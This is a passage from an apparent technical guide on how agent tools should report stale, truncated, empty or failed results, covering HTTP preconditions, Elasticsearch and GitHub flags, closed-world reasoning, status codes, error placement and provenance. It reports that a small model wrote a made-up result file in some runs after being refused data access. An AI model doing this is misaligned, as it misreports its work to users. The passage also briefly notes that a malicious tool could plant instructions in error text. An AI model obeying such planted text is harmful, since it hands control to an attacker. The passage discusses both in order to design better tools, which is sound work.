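If a fact changes at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability that it still holds after a time $\tau$ is $e^{-\lambda\tau}$. The exponent is the product of age and rate of change that mattered in ChurnBench. Better data can reduce only the first gap, so the probability that the fact holds at the time of action is at most

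$$e^{-\lambda\,(t_{\text{act}} - t_{\text{decide}})}$$

Suppose the stock count changes every four hours on average and the supplier reserves the parts an hour after the agent decides to order. If the count was half an hour old when the agent decided, the chance that it is still correct at the reservation is about 69%. If the count was verified at the moment of the decision, the chance is 78%, the highest that fresher data can make it. A change may not matter, since a drop from 142 to 137 still leaves enough for the order.

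Merimi and colleagues tested what happens when news arrives during the second gap. In one of their invented cases, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 a grid operator announces emergency works that will cut power to the restaurant's district. The assistant can change its choice until 19:00, but the notice lists only a substation, so the assistant has to connect the substation to the restaurant.

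In one set of 75 such decisions, 48 needed changing. Without any later news, the system kept the original choice without asking the model, so accuracy was 36.0% for every model. When a keyword search gave the models matching notices, accuracy rose to 98.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 97.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85.3% for Qwen3-235B. When Qwen received every notice, its accuracy fell to 78.7% because irrelevant news led it to abandon good choices.

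Many of the remaining errors concerned time. In another set, Merimi and colleagues gave the models only the notices related to each decision. Qwen3-235B and the smaller Ministral 8B abandoned all 16 choices for which the disruption would end before the planned activity began, while Claude kept all 16. The notices included start and end times, and the prompt included the current time and the time of the activity, so the weaker models had every number they needed but still got the comparison wrong. This is a reason to let software compare the times and give the model the outcome. In the set of 75 decisions, a rule that removed notices about disruptions starting after the activity raised Qwen's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%. The rule corrected six decisions and made one wrong, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.12).

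The cases are synthetic, with short notices, a single deadline for each decision and many more relevant changes than on an ordinary day. Merimi and colleagues also assume that all news is true and that facts change at a constant rate, whereas stock may change in bursts. The percentages therefore don't show how often real decisions go out of date.

The stock agent can check the count again when it acts, which is simpler than monitoring the news. HTTP supports this too. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, an older standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, includes an `If-Match` header and a status code, 412, for a failed precondition. The agent could send the count's version label with its reservation, and if the record had changed, the stock system would reject the reservation with an explicit error, so the agent wouldn't act on an old number. For stock, a better condition is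 that at least 120 units remain, because a version label would also block the order when someone had bought only five.

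## How a result states that it is incomplete

A stock count from one minute ago can still be wrong if it leaves out a warehouse. A result can lose data at several points between the source and the model, and a different program can detect each loss. Suppose a manager at the parts supplier asks the agent which parts need reordering, and the stock system finds 128 rows.

| Cause of the loss | Example | Field that reports it | Program that can fill it in |
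|---|---|---|---|
| Page limit | The database sends 30 rows at a time | Returned count, total count, next-page cursor | Source |
| Size cap in the tool | The wrapper stops at 50 rows | Truncation flag | Tool |
| Size cap in the harness | The harness keeps the first 2,000 characters | Truncation notice in the text | Harness |
| Timeout | The database stops searching after two seconds | Timeout flag, total marked as a lower bound | Source |
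| Missing source | The Hull warehouse's system is down | List of failed sources | Tool that merges the sources |

The returned count is the easiest signal to supply, because the tool only has to count the rows it is about to send. It doesn't show whether the result is complete, since 30 rows may be the whole answer or only the first page. The total count does show this, but the source may have to examine every match to compute it, so some sources stop early and give a lower bound. A next-page cursor is a string that the agent sends back to get the next rows. A truncation flag shows that a program left something out, but usually not how much.

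Fields such as `truncated` describe only the output of the program that wrote them, so a harness that shortens a tool's result has to report its own cut. For example, the stock tool can return all 128 rows with `truncated: false`, and the harness can then cut the text to 40 rows without changing the flag.

Timeouts need particular care because the work may continue after the tool reports one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a test in which the author's harness reported that a command with a 3-second limit had timed out, but the command kept running and finished its side effect. If a stock reservation kept running in this way, an agent that retried it could reserve the parts twice.

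### Partial results in search interfaces

By default, the search engine Elasticsearch returns the ten best matches and a total, which has a value and a relation. According to Elastic's *The _search API*, the relation "eq" means that the value is exact, and "gte" means that there are at least that many matches. Exact counting slows down large searches, so Elasticsearch counts accurately only up to 10,000 matches unless the client changes the setting. If a wrapper copies the value and drops the relation, the agent will read 10,000 as the total for a search with two million matches.

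Even "eq" can be misleading. A client can ask each shard to stop at its first match. In Elastic's sample response, the total is then 1, the relation is "eq" and another field, `terminated_early`, is true, but the real number of matches may be higher. In *Elasticsearch inaccurate shard state when timed_out is true*, a thread on Elastic's forum, a user posted a response in which `timed_out` was true, all 40 shards were listed as successful and the total of 2,229,157 was marked "eq". The user knew the total was wrong. This is only one report, but it fits the documentation. A shard that runs out of time contributes the matches it has found so far, and apparently it still counts as successful.

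Elasticsearch also lists the shards that failed, but it reports a repeated error on the same index only once, so the list can be shorter than the number of failures. A stock tool that did the same might name Hull and leave out Bristol. OpenSearch, a search engine derived from Elasticsearch, returns partial results by default when a request hits an error or a timeout, and a client has to turn this off to get an error instead.

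A model that sees only some of these fields can easily draw the wrong conclusion, so the wrapper should combine them:

```
complete = not timed_out
           and not terminated_early
           and failed_shards == 0
           and relation == "eq"
           and returned == total
```

The code-hosting service GitHub uses a simpler format, in which a search response begins with `total_count` and `incomplete_results`, followed by the matches. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search* explains that if a query exceeds the time limit, the service returns the matches it has found and sets `incomplete_results` to true. A true value therefore means that the results may be incomplete, since the search may already have found every match.

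An `incomplete_results` value of false doesn't guarantee completeness either. GitHub's documentation links the flag only to the time limit. GitHub also searches at most 4,000 of the repositories that match the filters and returns at most 1,000 results per search. If a query names two repositories and the user can access only one, the response contains matches from that one and no error about the other. An agent searching for every use of an outdated function could therefore receive `incomplete_results: false` and still miss a whole repository.

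### A flag at the end of a long result

Another GitHub endpoint lists the files in a repository. *REST API endpoints for Git trees* gives a limit of 100,000 entries and 7 MB for a full listing. If the repository exceeds it, the response includes `truncated: true`, and the page recommends fetching one subfolder at a time. In the sample responses, this flag comes after the list of files.

A harness that cuts a 7 MB response to its first 100,000 characters keeps less than 2% of it and loses the flag at the end, which shows that GitHub had already cut the result. Unless the harness adds a notice, the agent just sees a long list that stops. Even with a notice, the agent learns only about the harness's cut, and it would have to retrieve the remaining text to the end to find GitHub's flag.

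Completeness fields should come before the data, because field order determines what remains when a harness truncates the text. Programmers may never think about this, since field order has no meaning in JSON. GitHub's search response avoids the problem by putting its counts and flag first.

A harness can also reject an oversized result instead of cutting it. Xpoz's *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code* quotes an error from Claude Code for a response of 25,013 tokens, 13 over the limit. The agent received none of the data, only the response size, the limit and advice to use pagination, filtering or limit parameters. Like SWE-agent's refusal to list more than 50 matches, this requires another call but makes it obvious that data is missing.

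### What a cut by position removes

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measures how much tool output a harness removed before the model could read it. The agent searched recordings of a Linux system's activity for the causes of deliberately injected faults. Its harness converted each tool result to JSON text and kept only the beginning if the text was longer than 6,000 characters.

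In 720 runs, the tools returned 11,189 results. The harness truncated 3,827 of them, about a third, and every truncated result became invalid JSON. The agent didn't need the space this saved, since the longest prompt in any run took up 5.75% of the model's context window.

The losses were very uneven because the fields always came in the same order. Among the cut results, the early list, of processes that had started during the recording, reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls. The late list, of processes that were already running, reached it in 4.7%. The agent identified 40 to 55 of 60 faults when the process responsible had started during the recording, and 0 to 24 of 60 when it was already running.

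Sehgal and colleagues first attributed this gap to a limit on what such recordings can show. The delivery figures suggested that their own harness was partly responsible, but they don't prove it, because faults in running processes may be harder to find. When the team fixed the truncation, it also added two analysis tools, so a later gain in accuracy could have come from either change.

The loss of data is easier to establish, because the team had stored both the full results and the text the model received. They ran 864 stored results through the original truncation method and a repaired one that removes whole rows. Every result over the limit broke under the original method, and none broke under the repaired one. Only 2.5% of these calls were affected, compared with a third in the main evaluation, and the paper does not explain the difference. But most of the broken results came from tools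 that return lists, and half of the process listings broke.

They also replayed the cut on a recording from a production system with 21 containers (isolated environments for running programs). One service had too little processor time. The listing was 33,370 characters long, more than five times the limit. The original cut kept 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late list, which held the evidence about the slow service. No model took part, so the replay doesn't show what an agent would have concluded from the shortened listing.

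### More work for the same answers

Sehgal and colleagues tested whether the cut also causes wrong answers. They kept the agent, model, tools and task the same, wrote down their predictions, and then put individual defects back into the repaired harness. The results below are for faults whose process started during the recording. All figures except the correct answers are medians per run.

| Harness | Correct | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Findings per computation |
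|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Cut by position | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Cut by position, fields reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Fields reversed, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 |

The cut did not reduce the number of correct answers, so an evaluation that recorded only those would not have shown the agent's extra work. The agent made 28% more tool calls with the original field order and 43% more with the reversed order, while input tokens rose by only 5% and 14%. It ran about twice as many computations but recorded the same number of findings, 11.

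Sehgal and colleagues meant the reversed order to cause errors. They predicted that accuracy would drop because the list with the responsible process moved to the end, where the cut would delete it. The cut deleted the process from every listing, yet the agent still named it in all 15 runs. The agent had computed its own sorted tables. The process produced 14% of recorded events, more than any other, so it appeared in the first rows of those tables, which the cut did not delete.

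Sehgal and colleagues infer that a cut causes wrong answers only when the agent has no other way to find the missing fact. That seems plausible for the reordering task too. An agent can look up a part whose row is missing if it already knows the part number, but it has no reason to look up a part it has never seen.

A further test used the production recording, where the evidence about the slow service was only in the late list. The agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in none of 5 runs with the original cut. This supports the inference only weakly, because if the cut made no difference, all three correct runs would still fall in the repaired group about 12% of the time. The three repaired runs that failed did so for reasons unrelated to missing data. Sehgal and colleagues consider it an open question whether the cut caused the gap in accuracy, and their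 evidence comes from one harness, one model and one kind of task.

Other harnesses use the same kind of cut. Sehgal and colleagues read the code of seven agent frameworks and found two general-purpose functions that cut by position. LangChain's core library keeps the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and smolagents removes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. Three frameworks don't cut tool output at all, so the context window is the only limit, and one cuts only its own logs. The seventh has a shell-command component that removes whole lines and adds a notice.

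### A cut that respects structure

Suppose each row in the list of 128 parts takes 50 characters in JSON and the harness allows 2,000 characters. The Hull warehouse did not answer, and the tool records this in a field after the rows. A cut by position would keep 39 whole rows and part of the 40th, and it would delete the field about Hull. The partial row can mislead the agent, because a cut after the second digit of 142 leaves 14.

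A cut that respects structure takes more steps:

1. Keep the result as data. If the harness has already received text, it parses the text back into rows.
2. Reserve space for the metadata, here 300 characters, and put it before the rows. This leaves 1,700 characters.
3. Sort the rows by how much they matter to the request. For reordering, the parts with the least stock come first.
4. Add whole rows until the next one would not fit. At 50 characters each, 34 rows fit.
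5. Fill in the counts. The total is "at least 128", because Hull may have more parts that need reordering.
6. Add a way to get the remaining rows.
7. Parse the finished text as a check and compare the number of rows with the returned count.

The model then receives:

```
{
  "returned": 34,
  "total": "at least 128",
  "truncated": true,
  "sites_failed": ["Hull"],
  "order": "lowest stock first",
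  "next": "use cursor 34, or filter by site",
  "rows": [
    {"part": "M8-0417", "site": "Leeds", "available": 3},
    ...
  ]
}
```

This version has five fewer rows than the cut by position, but the agent can see that 94 known rows are missing and that one site did not respond. If another program later shortens the text to 20 rows, the returned count at the top will still be 34, which helps to expose the cut.

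If the result contains several lists, the tool should give each one its own share of the space, or a long first list will push out the others, as it did in the Linux recordings. If the agent may need a sum, the tool should compute it over all the rows before it cuts any, because otherwise the agent could add up only the 34 rows it has.

Joshi's rule is that a harness should limit the size of every result but keep the full output retrievable, for instance in a file. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) illustrates a risk of this approach. Agents that read a long report through a table of contents computed the correct value about as often as agents that received the report directly, but they gave it as their answer less often.

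### Whether agents ask for the rest

A cursor helps only if the agent uses it. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as code hosts and project trackers. After a response that exceeded the size limit, the agents never requested a second part. This finding did not hold in two other sets of logs. The study counted only requests with an explicit cursor, so it would have missed an agent that ran a narrower search instead.

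If agents often stop after the first part, the choice of rows in it matters more than the cursor. Petrova and colleagues tested the effect of order on 100 tasks in which a model was given a list of files and had to pick the one responsible for a bug. Sorting the files by keywords put the right one first in 70% to 72% of the lists, up from 50%. The accuracy of five models changed by −2.8 to +2.2 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. Petrova and colleagues conclude that the right item has to be in the first part but need not be at the top. They did not test this directly, because they chose tasks where the right file was among the candidates. For the stock list, their conclusion suggests that sorting matters because it decides which 34 rows the agent sees, and that the order of those rows matters much less.

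The wording of the truncation notice may also affect what agents do next. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) searched 600 published runs of coding agents for signs of truncation. The runs came from two harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each with two models. Of 56,164 tool results, 518 contained a truncation marker. In 468 of these, the marker came with guidance, such as advice to search for specific lines, and the other 50 had only the marker.

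| Marker in the result | Cases | Next action narrowed the query |
|---|---|---|
| With guidance | 468 | 76.9% |
| Without guidance | 50 | 44.0% |

No agent repeated the identical command after either kind of marker. The difference in results between the two markers fits Anthropic's advice that a truncated response should suggest a better approach. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although with 50 cases the lower figure is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

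But these figures are observational, because nobody assigned the messages at random. The software that truncated a result also determined whether guidance appeared. If guidance came mainly from one harness, or mainly after searches, which are easy to narrow, the agents might have behaved differently even with identical messages. Some runs contained several markers, so the cases are not independent. The published collection also leaves out runs that reached their step limit, which would exclude an agent that kept rereading a long log until it ran out of steps. Kumar and Pandey's data also does not show whether agents that narrowed their queries recovered the missing content correctly.

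An experiment could settle this by cutting the same results in the same place, adding guidance to a random half, and comparing the final answers. It would have to log the full length of each result and every cut. *Harness or Model?* (2026) did not log these when it compared tool output caps of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on 12 coding tasks. An earlier version of the paper concluded that truncation did not explain the harness's costs. The revised version calls the test inconclusive, partly because the logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so nobody can tell whether the lower cap ever cut anything.

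## Telling an empty result from an unknown one and from a failure

A truncated list still gives the agent some rows to work with. An empty list gives it none, and the reasons for the emptiness can call for opposite actions. Suppose a clinic's agent is preparing a prescription for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and looks up the patient's allergies:

```json
{"patient": "4471", "allergies": []}
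```

This result has at least five readings:

- The patient has no known allergies. A nurse asked and noted the answer.
- Nobody recorded an allergy in this system. A doctor may have written "rash after penicillin" in a free-text note that the tool does not search.
- Nobody asked. The patient may have arrived unconscious.
- The agent may not see the entries, because its account lacks permission.
- The lookup failed, and the wrapper returned an empty list instead of an error.

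When a tool returns an empty allergy list, the agent can rely on it only if someone asked and the patient reported no allergies. If nobody asked or recorded the answer, someone should ask the patient now. If the agent lacks permission to see the record, a person with access should check it. If the lookup failed, the agent should call the tool again. An empty list looks the same in all four cases, so the tool needs another field to distinguish them.

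### Closed and open worlds

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described two ways to interpret what a database leaves out. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the database does not list or imply is false. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a user can conclude that the flight does not connect those cities. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry means only that the answer is unknown.

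In one of Reiter's examples, a database covers four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C), and holds four facts: a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. The query "Who does not teach B?" returns c and d under the closed-world assumption. In an open world it returns an empty set, because the database contains no statement that c or d does not teach B. To get the expected answer there, the school would also have to store the eight negative facts, and in most domains negative facts far outnumber positive ones. The closed-world assumption avoids the need to store them, but Reiter stresses that it presumes total knowledge of the domain.

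The closed-world assumption can also contradict the data. Suppose a patient had a rash after taking two drugs together, and the record contains "allergic to amoxicillin or ibuprofen". Neither allergy follows from this entry alone, so the assumption makes both false, although the entry implies that at least one is real. Reiter gives the general form of this problem and shows that it cannot arise in a database of plain single facts.

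Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, consider both assumptions too extreme. With the open-world assumption, a system can never answer "no". With the closed-world assumption, it answers "no" even when it should take no position. The closed world suits a company's database of its own orders, while the open world suits a general knowledge base built from web pages. An agent may use both through similar tools, and `[]` looks the same from either. (MCP has a field called `openWorldHint`, but it concerns whether a tool interacts with outside systems.)

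One intermediate rule, the partial completeness assumption, treats a list with at least one entry as complete and an empty list as unknown. Razniewski and colleagues report that it often holds in knowledge bases. It would be dangerous for allergy records, because a patient whose only recorded allergy is to nuts would count as having no drug allergy.

### NULL and three-valued logic

Relational databases mark a missing value with NULL. In SQL, their standard query language, comparing a number with NULL gives a third truth value, unknown. Negating unknown also gives unknown. "True or unknown" is true, because one true part is enough, but "false or unknown" is unknown. A query returns only rows that make its condition true.

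Suppose the stock table lists 100 units of a part in Leeds, 42 in Bristol and NULL in Hull, whose system has not reported. A query for sites with fewer than 50 units returns Bristol, and a query for sites with 50 or more returns Leeds. Hull appears in neither result, so an agent that runs both could conclude that the supplier has only two warehouses. SQL's `SUM` function skips NULL and returns 142, with no sign that a site is missing. When no rows match, `SUM` returns NULL. Programmers often convert that to 0, which makes missing data look like zero stock.

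NULL is also ambiguous. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (Razniewski, 2014) illustrates this with a story about a programmer whose software crashes on a NULL grade. The NULL could mean that the course doesn't give grades or that the teacher hasn't decided on one yet. The programmer has to change the database to store these cases differently. A tool developer can't tell them apart in the wrapper either, because NULL looks the same in both cases.

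### Declaring where silence means "no"

In the same story, a school official sees that the number of top maths grades at middle schools has dropped by 37%. Her assistant phones several schools, which all report normal results. The database administrator then explains that the data has not arrived yet. The IT department could easily have recorded which schools had submitted their grades, but nothing connected that information to the figure on the official's screen.

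A local completeness statement makes this connection. It declares that a source is complete for a specified part of its data, so that silence means "no" there and "unknown" elsewhere. Levy (1996), in *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases*, introduced these statements. In Razniewski's notation, $R^i$ is the ideal version of a table, which contains every true row, and $R^a$ is the available version. The statement has the form

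$$R^i(\bar{t}),\; G^i \;\rightarrow\; R^a(\bar{t})$$

In words, if a row $\bar{t}$ belongs in the table and meets the condition $G$, then the available table contains it. For the parts supplier, a statement that the stock table is complete for Leeds would be

$$\text{stock}^i(p, s, q),\; s = \text{Leeds} \;\rightarrow\; \text{stock}^a(p, s, q)$$

where $p$ is the part, $s$ the site and $q$ the quantity. Suppose the agent looks for part M8-0990 in Leeds and finds no row. If Leeds did stock the part, the ideal table would have a row for it, and by the rule the available table would have that row too. It does not, so the agent can answer that Leeds has none. The same search for Hull also returns nothing, but no statement covers Hull, so the answer there is unknown.

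The tool can generate these statements from the supplier's nightly updates. If the Leeds batch arrived in full at 23:30, the table is complete for Leeds as of that batch, so the statement needs a time, as the count does. The statement does not show that the listed quantities are right, because Razniewski's framework assumes every available row is correct.

A true statement that one table is complete does not guarantee that every query using that table is complete. Suppose the stock table is complete for all parts in the current catalogue, but the tool's copy of the catalogue lacks a part that the supplier added this morning. A query that matches the two tables will return nothing for that part, although its stock row exists. Razniewski gives a similar example, in which a table of people is complete for all students but the table of students is missing one. Software can work out which queries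 a set of completeness statements covers, though Razniewski and colleagues note that this can take as much computation as answering the query, or more. If a tool has only a few fixed queries, its developer can avoid that computation by working out in advance when each query is complete.

If a source records only how many items there should be, it can return that number instead. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a knowledge base that lists 2 of Marie Curie's awards. If she received 37, the knowledge base contains about 5.4% of them. Similarly, a stock tool that has three of four expected warehouse reports can detect the gap without the contents of the missing report.

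### Vocabularies that separate the cases

Engineers in other fields have long had standard codes for why a result is missing. One example is the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. A mail program uses DNS to find which server accepts mail for a name. If the name does not exist, DNS returns the code `NXDOMAIN`, and the program returns the message to its sender. If the name exists but has no mail-server record, DNS returns `NOERROR` with an empty answer, and the program tries the name's ordinary address. If the DNS server could not complete the lookup, it returns `SERVFAIL`, and the program keeps the message and tries again later. A program that checked only whether the answer was empty could not choose between these actions.

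DNS also puts a time limit on negative answers. A cache may reuse "this name does not exist" only for the time specified in the reply, since someone may register the name later. Similarly, an agent that finds no part M8-0990 today should not assume next week that there is still no such part.

FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, has different codes for why a value is absent. They include `not-asked` for a question that nobody asked, `asked-declined` for one that the patient declined to answer, `masked` for information withheld for privacy, and `error` for a system failure. An empty list can also carry a reason, such as `nilknown`, which means that a clinician looked for entries and found none.

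Wikidata, a knowledge base that volunteers edit, separates two meanings that SQL's NULL combines. An editor can enter "no value" for the spouse of Elizabeth I of England, who never married. If someone has certainly died but nobody knows when, the editor can enter "unknown value" for the date of death. If a property has no entry at all, readers can't conclude from this whether a value exists.

| Situation | DNS | FHIR | Wikidata |
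|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing exists | `NXDOMAIN` or an empty `NOERROR` reply | `nilknown` | "no value" |
| A value exists but nobody knows it | – | `unknown` | "unknown value" |
| Nobody asked | – | `not-asked` | No entry |
| The caller may not see it | `REFUSED` | `masked` | – |
| The lookup failed | `SERVFAIL` | `error` | – |

### Status values for agent tools

An agent needs separate values only where it should act differently. It does not matter much to the clinic's agent whether nobody asked about allergies or nobody recorded the answer, because someone has to ask the patient in both cases. A short explanation can carry that detail. This leaves seven values:

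| Status | Meaning | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| `found` | The result contains data | Check its age and completeness, then use it |
| `none` | The source is complete for this question and has no match | Answer "no", stating what the search covered |
| `no_such_id` | The source has no item with this identifier | Check the identifier or search by name |
| `unknown` | There is no match, but the source may be incomplete | Try another source or ask a person |
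| `withheld` | The caller lacks permission | Stop and tell the user what access is missing |
| `bad_request` | The arguments are wrong | Correct them and call again |
| `failed` | The lookup did not finish | Call again if repetition is safe, then report the failure |

A tool should default to `unknown` and return `none` only when a completeness statement covers the question. Many wrappers in effect default to `none`, because they return an empty list whenever they have nothing else to return.

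When a tool combines several sources, it can use SQL's rule for "or". To find out whether any warehouse has a part, one `found` is enough, even if another site failed. But if Leeds and Bristol have none and Hull did not respond, the combined status is `unknown`:

```json
{
  "status": "unknown",
  "reason": "Hull did not respond",
  "none_at": ["Leeds", "Bristol"],
  "next": "call check_site with site=Hull",
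  "rows": []
}
```

Returning `withheld` can reveal that a record exists. A clinic, for example, may not want every caller to learn that a patient has a psychiatric file. Some web services therefore return "not found" for private items, which makes a permission problem look like a missing item. For a tool that must keep a record's existence secret, `unknown` is better than `none`, provided that the tool also returns `unknown` when there is no record.

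The next step suggested in an error message must be something the agent can do. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tests different error texts in 168 scenarios covering seven types of failure, including missing resources, missing permissions and rate limits. For expired credentials, one text gives a terminal command, which an agent without a terminal cannot run. Another gives the same fix as a call to the service's login tool.

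### The same error in different places

An agent can receive the right status and still take the wrong action. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether where an error appears in the conversation affects what the model does next. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of error. The model should repeat the call after a temporary error, correct the arguments after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after a permanent one.

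In one experiment, Woo and colleagues tested models on 60 invented scenarios with tools for looking up flights, orders and similar records. They either left the error in the tool result, or removed the failed call and its result and described the error in a note added to the user's message. They tried each version with and without a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." The table shows how often two of the models chose the correct next action.

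| Where the error appeared | Qwen3-8B: repeat | Correct | Stop | Llama-3.1-8B: repeat | Correct | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result | 0% | 2% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Tool result, with guidance | 8% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 93% | 10% |
| Note to the model | 100% | 95% | 60% | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Note, with guidance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With the plain tool result, Qwen3-8B almost always stopped and Llama-3.1-8B almost always called again, whatever the error. Each model seems to have a default response that suits some errors, so a test with only permanent errors would have given Qwen3-8B a perfect score. Guidance in the tool result got Qwen3-8B to correct its arguments but hardly ever to repeat a call. The same kind of guidance in the note worked every time. But the guidance names the desired action, so these scores measure whether a model follows advice,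 not whether it can diagnose an error.

Llama-3.1-8B stopped in none of 60 cases, even when the note ended with "Do not call any tool again". When Woo and colleagues put the message in a new user turn after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60. They then tested this form, which keeps the failed call in the conversation, on fresh scenarios. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors with the ordinary tool result, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the note followed it in a new turn. However, Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the new turn than with the note that replaced the call.

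Woo and colleagues built the new-turn form into an inference engine, the software that runs the model, and tested it on two benchmarks. The tools did not supply the kind of error, so the engine had to recognise each error from flags and text. On ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools fail during a task, the pass rate on explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and by 10.5 points for two models with 32 and 70 billion.

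| Fault in ToolMaze | 7–8B, before | 7–8B, after | 32–70B, before | 32–70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 60.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Temporary | 2.7% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Permanent | 48.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 62.0% |

The smaller models improved mainly by retrying calls after temporary faults. A pass on a permanent fault means only that the agent stopped calling tools, not that it completed the task.

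The engine attached correct guidance to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. It gave wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest, often because the text did not show what kind of error it was. Woo and colleagues compared it with a program that was given the exact kind of every fault and put the guidance in the ordinary tool result. That program did 16.8 points better with the smaller models and 18.5 points better with the larger ones, even though guidance had been less effective in that position. The comparison changes both the accuracy and the position of the guidance, but it suggests that a tool author should supply the kind of failure before worrying about where the harness displays it.

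On the 24 tasks from Kraishan's study of loud and quiet failures, the engine's notes made no measurable difference to scores on explicit errors (−1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones). Exact knowledge of the fault did not help either. Scores depend on the final state after many steps, which one better decision may not change. The engine gave no guidance when a tool was missing, because the right response depends on the task.

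In a test with only six tasks, a data service refused a coding agent access. With the notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, Qwen3-8B reported it in 67% of its runs and wrote a made-up result file in 33%, while Qwen3-32B did each in 50%. Because the test was small and none of the experiments included a frontier model, stronger agents may not show effects of the same size.

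The new turn also creates a security risk, which Woo and colleagues did not test. Their note copies the tool's error text into a user message, where a model may give it more authority, so a malicious tool could put instructions in its errors. A harness could reduce this risk by copying only a status value and a fixed sentence of guidance into the new turn, and leaving the error text in the tool result.

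## Records of origin and checks that data is unchanged

A `found` status shows the agent that a lookup worked, but not where the value came from or whether a program altered it on the way. Provenance is a record of where data came from and what people and programs did to it. Checksums and signatures can show whether the data has changed since someone computed them.

### A stock figure's history in PROV

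The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general model of provenance. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a stock count. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is responsible for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a running program. A PROV agent is therefore a much broader idea than an AI agent. These are the main relations:

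| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `wasGeneratedBy` | An activity produced an entity |
| `used` | An activity used an entity |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | One entity came from another |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | An agent had a role in an activity |
| `wasAttributedTo` | An agent is responsible for an entity |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | One agent acted for another |

Take again the shelf count from Monday evening, which a nightly export wrote to the stock database. This time the stock tool returns a cached copy of the database row. In PROV's notation, leaving out the lines that declare each item, the history is:

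```
wasAssociatedWith(ex:scan, ex:worker12)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:count, ex:scan, 2026-10-05T18:00:00Z)

used(ex:export, ex:count)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:row, ex:export, 2026-10-05T23:30:00Z)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:row, ex:count)

used(ex:cacheFill, ex:row)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:copy, ex:cacheFill, 2026-10-06T09:10:00Z)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:copy, ex:row)

used(ex:toolCall, ex:copy)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:result, ex:toolCall, 2026-10-06T09:14:00Z)
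wasDerivedFrom(ex:result, ex:copy)
```

A program can follow the derivations back from the result to the scan. The record needs the derivation lines because an activity can use something that doesn't affect what it produces. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, the export may read a price list that doesn't affect the count. PROV has no rule for deciding when one entity derives from another, so the programmer who writes the record has to decide.

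If a customer buys five units at 08:00 on Tuesday, the old count stops being valid. PROV can record this with the relation `wasInvalidatedBy`, but only if a program connects the sale to the count. Otherwise the history above remains accurate and the agent still receives 142. *Pramana* (2026) notes that PROV describes how to record a derivation but leaves its verification to each field.

### What the agent needs from the record

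The agent doesn't need most of this history to decide whether to promise 120 units. It needs to know the original source, when the units were counted, whether the result is a copy, and any step that changed what the number means, such as subtracting reserved units. The worker's identity, the version of the export program and the times of intermediate steps are mainly useful in an audit. For example, if a scanner turns out to be faulty, an auditor can use them to find every result that came from it.

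The tool can give the agent a short summary and an identifier for the full record:

```json
{
  "available": 142,
  "source": "shelf scan",
  "counted_at": "2026-10-05T18:00:00Z",
  "read_from": "cached copy of nightly export",
  "reserved_units": "not subtracted",
  "provenance_id": "stock-88213"
}
```

An auditor may also want to know who wrote the record. In PROV, a named set of statements, called a bundle, can be an entity with its own provenance. The supplier could then show whether the export program wrote the history or somebody reconstructed it later.

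### How checksums and signatures work

A checksum is a short value that a program computes from data. A simple one adds up the character codes. For the text "142", the sum is 49 + 52 + 50 = 151. If an error changes the text to "143", the sum becomes 152 and the recipient can detect the change. But "124" also gives 151, so this checksum misses swapped digits.

A cryptographic hash function avoids such coincidences in practice. SHA-256, a common one, turns data of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. To protect the nightly export with it:

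1. The export program computes the hash of the finished file.
2. It sends the file and the hash to the stock tool.
3. The tool computes the hash of the file it received.
4. If the two hashes differ, the tool rejects the file and requests it again.

Download pages often use the same method. For example, the research archive Zenodo lists an MD5 hash beside the file for *Artifact for "Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis"* (2026). MD5, an older hash function, is good enough to detect accidental damage, but an attacker can prepare two different files with the same hash.

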